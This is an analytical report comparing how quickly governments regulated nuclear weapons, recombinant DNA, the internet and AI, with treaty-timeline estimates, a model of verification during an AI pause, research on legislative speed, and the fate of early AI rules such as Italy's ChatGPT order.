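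| Group | Average years | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the Soviet Union or Russia | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 | 20% |
| Inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 9.4 | 20% |
| All multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 3.2 | 30% |

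The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it mainly because he expects frightened governments to negotiate faster. He also made smaller upward adjustments because AI is harder to verify than many weapons and international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War.

Without the inspection agreements, the weighted average falls sharply, to 3.3 years. These agreements are the least similar to the one Guest had in mind, because each was a deal between one country and the IAEA to carry out an existing treaty. A reader who leaves them out should expect a somewhat shorter negotiation than Guest did.

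Survivorship bias is a more serious problem, and it works in the opposite direction. All five groups contain only agreements that governments completed, so they leave out the Baruch Plan and the talks on autonomous weapons. Guest dealt with this by making the four years conditional on serious negotiations. He put the chance of such negotiations at about 40%, assuming that the risk awareness moment had already arrived in both countries and that at least ten experienced specialists were working mainly on getting an agreement. The 40% is mostly his own judgement, because he could find no good data on how often proposed agreements succeed. If four years is the median, his numbers imply about a 20% chance that the two countries would sign within four years of the risk awareness moment, and less than a 40% chance that they would sign within eight.

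Guest also thought it 70% likely that, within six months of being signed, the agreement would be in force or countries would mostly be following it anyway. The Council of Europe's convention has gone more than four times as long without entering into force, but countries did not sign it in fear of a catastrophe. It took 29 months to negotiate, which is within Guest's range. This only weakly supports his estimate, because the convention requires much less of its members and did not need China's agreement.

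Later in 2023, another forecaster adopted Guest's estimate of four years after first guessing one or two. The forecaster gave at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time to put such an agreement in place before AI made it useless, and a 60% chance that leaders would reach the risk awareness moment by 2026.

Guest's estimate counts from the point at which governments are concerned enough to consider stopping dangerous training runs and admitting inspectors. Nothing that Washington and Beijing have announced so far goes nearly that far, so they have probably not reached that point. If the talks between Trump and Xi in autumn 2026 did mark it, a signed agreement would come in late 2030 by his estimate, with a range from late 2028 to late 2034.

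## The four technologies on the same clock

AI's regulatory lag for any given law is about ten years longer when counted from AlexNet than from ChatGPT. The other three technologies also have early and late starting dates, so a fair comparison has to use either the early date or the late date for all four.

In the table, the first row for each technology starts with a demonstration by researchers. The second starts when the technology reached the outside world: the Trinity test, the first medicine made with recombinant DNA (human insulin, which American regulators approved in October 1982), the web, and ChatGPT. The figures are years from the start to a law's adoption or a treaty's entry into force. A minus sign means the document or rule came before the start, and "over" means the wait has not ended.

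| Technology and start | Recognition | First binding rule | First general statute | First proposal for a treaty | First treaty in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, from fission (1938) | 0.8 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 18.6 |
| Nuclear, from Trinity (1945) | −5.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Recombinant DNA, from the easier method (1973) | 1.1 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 19.0 | 30.2 |
| Recombinant DNA, from insulin (1982) | −8.3 | −6.3 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 20.9 |
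| Internet, from ARPANET (1969) | 0.3 | 15.0 | 30.6 | 27.3 | 34.7 |
| Internet, from the web (1991) | −2.2 | 4.5 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 12.9 |
| AI, from AlexNet (2012) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 11.7 | 6.9 | Over 14.2 |
| AI, from ChatGPT (2022) | −0.8 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −3.2 | Over 4.0 |

Officials noticed all four technologies early. A Pentagon task force reported on the security of shared computers in February 1970, months after ARPANET's first message, and congressional investigators warned about the internet's weak security two years before the web. The White House published a report on AI in October 2016. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, China drafted rules that mentioned AI-generated text. Most of the delay therefore came after officials had noticed the technology, and some of it was deliberate. Vermeer notes that a 1994 National Research Council report discussed regulation and ethics on the internet.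 The following year, the US government handed the network's backbone to private companies.

The first binding rules vary greatly in reach. The NIH guidelines covered only laboratories the agency ran or funded, and California's 2018 law covered only certain automated accounts. China adopted its deep synthesis rules five days before ChatGPT's release, so the gap between them rounds to zero. The web's first binding rule was the Communications Decency Act, but the Supreme Court soon struck down its criminal penalties for indecency.

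A general statute is a law that is written for the technology and covers companies throughout a jurisdiction. Denmark passed the first one on gene technology in June 1986. The entry for the internet is the EU's E-Commerce Directive of June 2000, which required online businesses to identify themselves and set the conditions for hosts' liability. The entry for AI is the AI Act.

### Which rankings hold

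| Interval | Fastest to slowest, from the demonstration | Fastest to slowest, from public arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Internet, nuclear, DNA, AI | DNA, nuclear, internet, AI |
| First binding rule | DNA, AI, nuclear, internet | DNA, AI, nuclear, internet |
| First general statute | Nuclear, AI, DNA, internet | Nuclear, AI, DNA, internet |
| First proposal for a treaty | AI, nuclear, DNA, internet | AI, nuclear, internet, DNA |
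| First treaty in force | Nuclear, DNA, internet (AI undecided) | Nuclear, internet, DNA (AI undecided) |

AI comes second for both binding rules and general statutes, whichever kind of start one uses. The internet comes last for both.

Mixing the two kinds of start can put AI either first or last, even if every date is correct. Counted from AlexNet, AI's first binding rule took six years, longer than any of the other three technologies took from their public arrival. Counted from ChatGPT, it took no time, which is faster than the other three from their demonstrations.

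AI's second place for general statutes also depends on how the comparison is made. Britain's regulations of 1978 covered every company doing genetic manipulation, but they were made under a workplace safety act. If they count as a general statute, recombinant DNA moves to first place and AI drops to third. AI also drops to third if its time is measured to December 2027, when the AI Act's duties for hiring software are due to apply. Its second place also depends on including Europe, because Congress has passed a general statute for only one of the four technologies, nuclear energy.

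The results in the treaty column depend heavily on the choice of treaty. The column uses the Budapest Convention for the internet, but a UN copyright treaty written largely for the internet entered into force in March 2002, 10.6 years after the web. If that treaty counts, the internet was faster than nuclear technology when measured from the later start. AI could still come first in this column. To be faster than nuclear technology, a treaty on AI would have to enter into force by about May 2031, counting from AlexNet and fission, or by December 2034, counting from ChatGPT and Trinity.

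### Earlier comparisons

The account of the T0/T1/T2 framework describes AI's timelines as compressed by historical standards. It gives 23 years for aviation (counted from a flight), 58 for the telephone (counted from a patent), and four for nuclear power. The nuclear figure fits only if the count starts with the first reactor in 1942. Starting from the discovery of fission would give almost eight years, and starting from the Trinity test would give one.

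The endpoints also differ. The telephone's 58 years end with the creation of the Federal Communications Commission, but Congress had already put interstate telephone companies under an older commission in 1910, 34 years after Bell's patent. The account includes whichever country acted first on AI, usually China, but uses an American figure for aviation. Britain passed an Aerial Navigation Act in 1911, less than eight years after the Wright brothers' first flight. AI rules probably came sooner than aviation rules, but by a much smaller margin than in these figures.

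Failure-First reaches the opposite conclusion with its Governance Lag Index. It compares AI's median of about 67 months with 12 to 36 months for a new type of aircraft, 24 to 48 for a new reactor design and 36 to 84 for a new class of drug. The three ranges are how long a manufacturer waits for approval from an existing regulator, usually before the public is exposed to the product. The AI figure is how long a known problem continues without an enforceable rule while people are using the product. The two kinds of delay are not comparable, because a long approval time can be a sign of caution.

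Failure-First attributes the difference to institutional readiness, because "aviation regulators existed before commercial aviation". That is not true of the United States, where a scheduled airline was selling tickets in Florida in 1914, twelve years before the Air Commerce Act. Approval times still suggest how quickly an AI regulator might work once it has the staff and the powers, but not how long it takes to create one.

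### How far each technology had spread

A rule that arrives after three years may be early for a slow-spreading technology and late for a fast-spreading one. The next table shows roughly how widespread each technology was when its first general rule took effect.

| Technology | First general rule took effect | Extent of use at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | August 1946 | Nine American bombs at the end of the year |
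| Recombinant DNA | 1986 | A handful of approved medicines and no modified food crops on sale |
| Internet | January 2002 | About 500 million users |
| AI | August 2025 | About 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT alone |

The bomb count comes from declassified American records, the internet figure from the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency), and the ChatGPT figure from OpenAI.

The internet and AI are the easiest to compare. The EU's directive for online businesses and its rules for general-purpose models each arrived when roughly 8% of the world's population used the technology. The web took more than ten years to reach that share and ChatGPT took less than three, so the AI rules arrived almost four times as fast. The AI figure is probably too low, because it leaves out people who used only other companies' products.

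When rules come later, the technology can be far more entrenched by the time they take effect. About 5.4 billion people were online when the Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the world had some 38,000 nuclear warheads when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

The account of the T0/T1/T2 framework estimates the gap between AI adoption and regulation directly, by comparing how fast each grew. The share of American businesses using AI rose 8.4-fold, from 5.2% in January 2023 to 43.8% in September 2025, while the number of binding rules rose 2.4-fold. It concludes that adoption grew about 3.5 times as fast. The ratio means little, because one statute can bind every company in a country. Surveys also disagree widely about how many businesses use AI.

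### How much AI changed while Europe made its rules

AI also became more capable during the wait. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. METR, which evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive measure, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete about half the time.

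| Stage of the AI Act | Best index score by then | Longest tasks by then |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, April 2021 | None available | 9 seconds |
| Political agreement, December 2023 | 126 | 9 minutes |
| Adoption, June 2024 | 129 | 9 minutes |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply, August 2025 | 148 | 110 minutes |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extends the index back only to December 2021, eight months after the proposal. The best model then scored about 109, with a 90% interval from 89 to 116. The best score at the time of the proposal cannot have been higher, so it probably rose by at least 40 points between the proposal and the first duties for general-purpose models. That is more than the gap between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. By METR's measure, the tasks became about 700 times as long.

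Nearly half of the rise on the index came after the EU adopted the law. The best score rose by less than three points in the 15 months before adoption and by 19 in the 14 months after it. Epoch AI estimates that the rate increased from about 8 points a year to 15 around April 2024, with an uncertainty range of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. It later put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. In November 2026, its newsletter reported a record score of 174, when the duties for hiring software were still more than a year away.

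Such growth can make a rule outdated, as the Act's computing threshold shows. Lawmakers presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about twice that. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took less than half of the threshold and scored 13 points higher than GPT-4. The threshold had therefore become a poor guide to capability before the related duties took effect. The European Commission can still correct for this by designating models below the threshold.

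A 40-point gain on the index does not measure how much more useful or dangerous the models became. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a gain of 15 points from 85 is not really the same step as a gain of 15 from 115. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

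Nuclear weapons also changed while governments deliberated. When Baruch presented his plan in 1946, the largest nuclear explosion had released the energy of a little over 20,000 tons of TNT. By the time the IAEA's statute took effect in 1957, the record was 15 million tons, roughly 600 or 700 times as much. An American test had set that record in March 1954, less than nine years after Trinity. AI task length grew by a similar factor in a little over four years, though explosive power and task length are too different for the similarity to mean much.

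### Computing growth and the time to catch a cheat

Technical progress can also weaken an agreement after governments have signed it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that both pause the development of advanced AI, and asks how much time the leader would have to react if the follower secretly resumed work.

The follower in the model starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. If both work at a steady rate, it catches up with a leader that has stopped after

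T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. Here G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because less remains to be learned, so the follower needs about 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

The gap stays the same during the pause, but both countries keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has more computing power and catches up sooner.

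| Month of the pause | Months for the follower to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Findings per month the countries will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

Suppose inspectors promise to detect a secret programme within ten months. That is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would already have overtaken the leader by the time inspectors found the programme.

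The last two columns add the countries' incentives. If inspectors would uncover cheating an average of *m* times a month, the chance of catching a cheat within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country values cooperation at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0, and being caught leads to the race. Cheating therefore gains a country nothing over cooperating if *m* is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and each unit of *m* would reduce that gain by 27, so it will accept an *m* of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. The two limits meet when *w*, the catch-up time, falls to 6.9 months, which happens at month 18.9.

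After that, inspections strong enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving their cost would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the original inspection cost.

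Gan chose the values to illustrate the mechanism, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Deterrence in the model is also weaker than it sounds, because a country that cheated would still have about a 68% chance of escaping detection in time. The result also depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting.

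The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. A treaty with a fixed inspection schedule will become less protective if computing power keeps growing, even if everyone complies. Governments could tighten inspections over time or limit new chips as well as new models. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time stops shrinking if the follower's research capacity stops growing. However, a limit on chips would need its own inspectors.

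### Why no single precedent fits

Vermeer, writing for the research organisation RAND, argues that AI is many technologies, although the comparison so far has treated it as one, and that the right precedent depends on features that vary between kinds of AI. He compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four such features: whether the technology is dangerous, whether it has both civilian and military uses, how hard the field is to enter, and whether there is something physical that governments can control.

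Nuclear technology has all four features. The internet relied on physical equipment and had military uses, but it posed no obvious danger to life at first, and entry became easier over time. Genetic engineering was dangerous and used physical materials that laboratories could contain, but it was fairly easy to take up. Encryption raised security concerns, but anyone with the right software could use it, and governments had almost nothing physical to control.

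The table above omits encryption, which would complicate the ranking. When academics invented public-key cryptography in the 1970s, American officials tried to apply existing arms-export rules, so the lag was close to zero. The controls lasted until around 2000, but determined users got strong encryption anyway, and American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. Some products kept the weaker "export-grade" versions, which contributed to security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer sees this history as a warning for anyone who hopes to control AI models by restricting the software itself.

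He therefore uses nuclear governance as a precedent for AI that is dangerous and expensive, internet governance for AI that is low-risk, and the governance of genetic engineering for AI that is dangerous but cheap.

Some of his classifications are debatable. He treats genetic engineering as having no military use, though he limits this claim to policy at the time of Asilomar. The Soviet Union already had a secret weapons programme by then. The three kinds of AI can also coexist. In 2026 a few companies train the largest models in enormous data centres, while anyone can download a smaller one.

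If Vermeer is right, ranking AI among the four technologies matters less than comparing each kind of AI with the precedent that fits it best. For everyday chatbots and image generators, that precedent is probably the internet, and governments have moved much faster on AI than they did on the internet. For the largest models, nuclear technology is the closer precedent, and AI governance has been slower. Congress passed a general nuclear law about a year after the Trinity test, but it has passed no general AI law in the four years since ChatGPT's release. Even the EU, the quickest to pass a broad AI statute, took 18 months from that release to adopt it and 32 months to apply its first duties to developers of the largest models.

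## Studies of whether speed predicts lasting and effective rules

AI got a general statute sooner after its start than the internet did, but later than nuclear technology. That ranking matters mainly if early rules last longer or work better than late ones. Four technologies are too few to test this, and nobody appears to have tested it on a larger set of technologies. The closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary laws, trade deals, peace talks and treaties. Most of these studies measured speed or results, but not both.

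### What makes rules quick

Whatever causes a rule to be made quickly may also affect how well it works. Rules made quickly could then work better or worse than rules made slowly, even if speed itself made no difference.

The wording of a law affects how quickly rules follow. Between 1950 and 1987, Congress passed 348 laws that gave the Department of the Interior, which manages public land and natural resources, new powers to make rules. In 69 of them Congress said the department "must" or "shall" issue a rule, and in the other 279 it said only that the department "may". About half of the commands led to a draft rule within a year, compared with fewer than a fifth of the permissions. After four years the shares were about 60% and 25%. The gap remained after controlling for the length of the law, the department's staff and backlog, and other factors.

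Congress may issue commands mainly when it already knows what it wants, so the figures probably overstate how much a command speeds up an agency. They also cover only one department, end in 1990 and follow rules only as far as the first draft. They suggest that a legislature in a hurry to regulate a new technology should order an agency to act, but they don't measure whether the quick rules were any good.

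Deadlines are less dependable. R Street, a libertarian think tank in Washington, counted 2,684 dated deadlines that Congress set for agencies over 20 years and found that the agencies missed 1,400 of them (*Regulation deadlines created by Congress are meaningless, report says*).

International agreements tend to take longer to negotiate when more countries are involved. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took an average of 28 months to negotiate. They used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that talks will conclude at any given moment. They estimated that doubling the number of parties cut that chance by about 36%, and that including countries from more than one region halved it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

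Moser and Rose also list the rounds of global trade talks. The first, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took six months, whereas the Uruguay Round involved 123 and took 91 months. The link between the number of countries and the length of the talks is weaker than they suggest. A round with 38 countries in 1950–51 took seven months, and one with 26 countries a decade later took 22 months. Later rounds also dealt with harder subjects than tariffs.

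Governments signed all 88 agreements in the sample. It leaves out failures such as the Free Trade Area of the Americas, which 34 governments had planned to complete by 2005, so it may understate how much extra parties slow negotiations. An AI agreement between the United States and China alone should still be quicker than one among dozens of countries. But trading partners usually expect to gain from a deal, and military rivals may not, so the 28 months is not a reliable estimate for AI.

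### Speed in exchange for a shorter commitment

Governments can also reach agreements faster by making shorter commitments. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that in a random sample of international agreements on different subjects, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term.

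The theory behind this result comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). In his model, countries first bargain over terms and then repeatedly decide whether to keep their word. Earlier theorists had argued that cooperation is easier when countries expect to deal with each other for a long time, because cheating puts more future cooperation at risk. Fearon agreed that this helps enforcement but argued that it also makes bargaining harder. If the terms will last for decades, a slightly better deal is worth a lot, so each side has more reason to hold out for it.

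Adding an expiry date may save negotiators more or less time than the factor of two suggests, because governments don't choose end dates at random. They may use them for minor agreements that would have been quick anyway, which would make the true saving smaller. But *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) finds that governments are more likely to set an end date when the future is uncertain. If uncertain subjects are also harder to negotiate, the true saving could be larger.

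A limited term doesn't guarantee that a treaty will be agreed quickly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was set to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it, yet nearly ten years passed between the first proposal and the signing. In 1995 the members made it permanent.

Temporary agreements seem well suited to a new technology, since governments know little about its effects and can renegotiate once they know more. They also make it harder to test whether quick rules last, because some of those rules will be intended to expire.

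### Treaties and executive agreements

That complication is central to a dispute about American agreements with other countries. A president can make a treaty, which two-thirds of the Senate must approve, or an executive agreement, which needs at most the approval of a simple majority in both houses of Congress. Congress has often given that approval in advance through a general law.

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) followed 7,966 agreements reported between 1982 and 2012, of which about 5% were treaties. A typical treaty had a 15% chance of ending during that period, compared with 50% for a typical executive agreement. The difference remained after he allowed for subject, partner country, president and the president's support in the Senate. Nyarko attributes it to the effort needed to win over two-thirds of the Senate, which presidents make only for commitments they take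 seriously.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out how long each agreement was meant to last. His method counts an agreement that expired on schedule as one that failed. In Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, more than half had an end date. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have one.

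Her best example is the 1962 coffee agreement, under which countries limited their exports to stabilise the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the agreement had a fixed term, so everyone knew the shares would be open to negotiation again. Governments revised the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Although the first agreement was short-lived, the cooperation lasted about 25 years.

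Koremenos is right that the analysis should include intended duration, which could explain much of the gap Nyarko found. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because some executive agreements have no end date and a hard Senate vote is some evidence of political support.

Nyarko did not measure how long any agreement took to approve, so his study does not show that slow procedures produce lasting commitments, even though treaties usually take longer to approve. If Nyarko is right that broad support makes treaties last, a treaty that won two-thirds of the Senate in a month would be as durable as one that took years.

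### Time pressure, errors and amendments

Pinfari's doctoral thesis, *Time to Agree* (2010), comes closer to testing haste itself. It compares 68 rounds of peace negotiations in territorial conflicts between 1990 and 2005. Little or no time pressure was consistently associated with more durable agreements, particularly when the issues were complex. High time pressure was associated with both broad and limited agreements.

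Pinfari used fuzzy-set analysis, which suits samples too small for most statistics. A researcher using it scores each case from 0 to 1 on conditions such as "high time pressure" and on outcomes such as "durable agreement", then looks for combinations of conditions that regularly occur with an outcome. The method doesn't estimate how much longer an agreement lasts without a deadline.

The thesis also examines four cases. In Bougainville, Papua New Guinea, mediators from New Zealand refused to set deadlines, which gave the rebel factions time to agree among themselves before the official talks. At Camp David in 2000, Israeli and Palestinian leaders worked under heavy pressure and reached no agreement. But the Dayton talks on Bosnia in 1995 also ended under extreme pressure, and that peace has lasted 31 years. Pinfari concludes that pressure can help in talks of this kind if mediators use it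 only to settle a few specific deadlocks.

Mediators often set deadlines because talks are stuck, so the hardest conflicts may get both the deadlines and the fragile agreements. Time pressure also differs from speed, since talks without a deadline can finish quickly. The finding is most relevant to summits where leaders must announce something by the last day, and less relevant to ordinary legislation, where lawmakers can usually try again the next year.

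Research on domestic rules also suggests that speed carries risks, though it has similar gaps. R Street (2018) reviewed earlier studies of deadlines for American agencies and found that deadlines speed up proposed rules somewhat but lead to poorer analysis and a higher risk of mistakes in carrying out the rules. Even with deadlines, the agencies worked more slowly than Congress wanted.

Lewallen (2016), in *Legislative Error and the "Politics of Haste"*, used corrections to bills in the US Senate from 1981 to 2012 to study drafting errors. The errors were related to one party controlling both houses of Congress, new majorities, inexperienced committee members and committees' workload. Funding for the office that helps senators draft bills could also affect the errors. Any of these factors could accompany haste, but none directly measures how long senators spent on a bill. Drafting errors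 are also a narrow kind of failure, because a law without them can still be bad.

Hungary is a better test case because its parliament suddenly became much faster. According to Corruption Research Center Budapest's *A magyar törvényhozás minősége 1998-2012* (2014), the average time from a bill's introduction to the law's publication was between 56 and 84 days under each government from 1998 to 2010. It fell to 41 days after Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010. Within a year, parliament had amended 26% of the laws published in 2011, compared with 4% to 10% of those published from late 2006 to 2009.

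The centre blames the faster process, in part because more bills came from individual members, who could skip the consultation that government bills go through. But Orbán's party had won a two-thirds majority and was writing a new constitution, which required changes to many laws. Parliament was also passing more laws (226 in 2012, up from 114 in 2008), and any new law can amend old ones. Parliament amended only 11% of the laws published in the second half of 2010 within a year of publication, compared with 17% of those published in the first half, before Orbán took office.

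A longer dataset also weakens the case against speed. From 1990 to 2014, parliament amended 738 laws in the same four-year term it passed them. Among these laws, the time from introduction to adoption was not significantly related to the number of amendments. Longer laws had more amendments, and laws that needed a two-thirds majority had fewer. The comparison leaves out laws that parliament did not amend during the term, so it can't show whether quick laws are more likely to need amending at all.

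Even a clear link between speed and later amendment would be hard to interpret for a new technology, because an amendment can either correct a careless mistake or take account of something nobody knew when the law was written. Most people would count the later loosening of the American rules on recombinant DNA, for example, as a success.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Durability is easier to measure than effectiveness, but a rule can last for decades without changing anything. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise the largest study of whether treaties achieve their aims, which they published with colleagues in 2022. The team found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, these covered 53 treaties.

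Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice that seemed to help; procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not.

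The study did not test whether treaties that governments negotiated or ratified quickly worked better than slow ones. It did find that treaties negotiated by smaller groups of countries tended to have larger effects, and smaller groups also finish sooner in Moser and Rose's data. A comparison of quick and slow treaties could therefore favor the quick ones just because fewer countries negotiated them.

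Individual treaties can support either view. In 1947, 23 countries agreed on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade after only six months of talks, and the synthesis associates that treaty with two of the largest benefits, less child labour and easier migration. It associates the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with the most harm. That convention took ten years to draft but entered into force less than ten months after its adoption, so whether it counts as fast depends on whether one measures the drafting or the entry into force.

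The harm itself is doubtful because every country except the United States has joined the convention, leaving researchers almost no outsiders to compare with its members. Chilton and Posner (2018) warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* that two things that both change steadily over decades can appear related even if neither affects the other, which can make a treaty look effective when it isn't. The same could happen with AI, where the numbers of laws, users and reported incidents have all been rising.

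The finding on enforcement rests on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties, two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28 had enforcement mechanisms. Outside trade and finance, the evidence therefore comes from only two treaties. Enforcement might well help an AI treaty, but this study offers only weak support for that.

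Treaties' effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that they were much smaller after ratification and absent after entry into force. He and Poirier think the negotiations themselves may change behaviour by bringing officials together and attracting public attention. Alternatively, governments may sign treaties when they were already about to change their behaviour.

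If negotiations produce most of a treaty's effect, the date it enters into force is a poor measure of when it begins to matter. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which still needs ratifications, could already have had much of its effect. That would be odd, because its main provisions don't bind anyone yet, and the synthesis included no AI treaty that could test it.

### Acting early or waiting

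Because the statistics don't settle whether early rules are better, the debate depends largely on arguments. In *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues for delay with the reasoning Dixit and Pindyck applied to investments. Lawmakers who can act now or later have what economists call a real option, which they give up when they pass a law. Like Kreps, Rinehart thinks waiting is usually acceptable because existing law already covers many harms from AI.

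The case for acting early rests on the Collingridge dilemma. As a technology becomes entrenched, a new rule may cost more or achieve less, so the option to regulate later loses value.

An invented example shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose a new technology has a 50% chance of being harmful. If it is, it will do 20 units of harm in the first year and 80 afterwards. A rule would prevent all the harm, at a cost of 8 units in the first year and 32 afterwards. At the end of the first year, lawmakers will learn whether the technology is harmful, but they cannot repeal a permanent rule.

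| Choice | Expected net benefit | The same, if delay halves the harm a later rule can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then regulate only if harmful | 0.5 × (80 − 32) = 24 | 0.5 × (40 − 32) = 4 |
| One-year rule, made permanent only if harmful | (0.5 × 20 − 8) + 24 = 26 | 26 |

In the middle column, a permanent rule is better than no rule, but waiting is better still because it avoids a pointless rule half the time. In the last column, waiting is the worst choice because the technology becomes entrenched during the year. With these numbers, waiting beats a permanent rule only if a later rule can still prevent more than 65% of the remaining harm.

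The benefit of waiting also depends on lawmakers learning something and acting on it. If they knew no more after a year, the best they could do would be to pass the rule anyway, for a net benefit of 8. Congress has mostly failed to act on what it has learned about Section 230.

Rinehart's comparison with finance leaves out irreversible harms. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied similar reasoning to land development, and concluded that uncertainty is a reason to hold back from a project that would permanently destroy a landscape. For AI, this means that legislators should move more slowly when a law is harder to reverse than the harm it prevents, and more quickly when the harm is harder to reverse. Rinehart replies that speculative risks are a poor reason for hasty state laws, and that for existential risks detection matters more than prevention. But detection is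 little use if it comes after the harm or if nobody has the authority to respond.

The temporary rule does best in both columns, which fits Koremenos's finding that governments prefer end dates when they are uncertain. However, the example makes the rule look better than it is by assuming that lawmakers will renew it exactly when they should. A divided legislature might let a useful rule lapse, and a busy one might renew a useless rule without looking at it. Companies might also put off expensive safety measures if they expect the rule to expire.

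A temporary rule must also let people keep learning about the technology. The 1976 NIH guidelines did this, but the 1985 British bill against embryo research would have stopped much of the work that later changed legislators' minds.

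## What became of the early AI rules

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, governments and companies had made four notable responses. Three years later, only China's is still binding. The EU took longer to pass its AI Act and has since postponed a large part of it.

| Response | Days after ChatGPT | State in December 2026 | Penalties under AI-specific law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | 120 | Lifted in April 2023; a court annulled the later fine | None, because Italy used privacy law |
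| White House voluntary commitments | 233 | Never withdrawn, but without an official monitor | None possible |
| China's generative AI measures | 258 | In force | Warnings and suspensions, with no national total |
| US executive order | 334 | Rescinded in January 2025 | None |
| EU AI Act | 610 | Partly applied, with the duties for high-risk systems postponed | None known |

The EU's entry is provisional. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. National authorities have been able to fine companies for prohibited uses since August 2025, but they report their fines to the Commission only once a year, so a small fine could have gone unnoticed.

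### Italy: a quick order and a late fine

Italy's order worked quickly. ANSA (2023) reported that OpenAI got ChatGPT back online in Italy by telling people more about how it used their data and giving them easier ways to exercise their rights. OpenAI also gave some of the new information to people outside Europe.

The formal case took much longer. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the data protection authority (the Garante) opened penalty proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November, 703 days after ChatGPT's release. The Garante repeated its earlier complaints about training data and age checks. It also found that OpenAI had failed to report a data breach and had never run the information campaign ordered in April 2023. The regulator therefore considered that OpenAI had not met all the conditions for its return.

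On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with an office in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. OpenAI had no EU office when it released ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order, and the Irish authority formally recognised it on 15 February 2024. The court held that because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision, it should then have sent the case to Ireland.

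The Garante had argued that only continuing breaches moved to Ireland and that finished ones stayed in Italy. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, since the conduct ended before OpenAI had an Irish office. The paper warns that DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating, could open an office just before the first fine and make every case collapse.

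That is still only a possibility, and the Italian case may not be over. The page for *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision by the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, now shows only a notice that the text has been temporarily removed.

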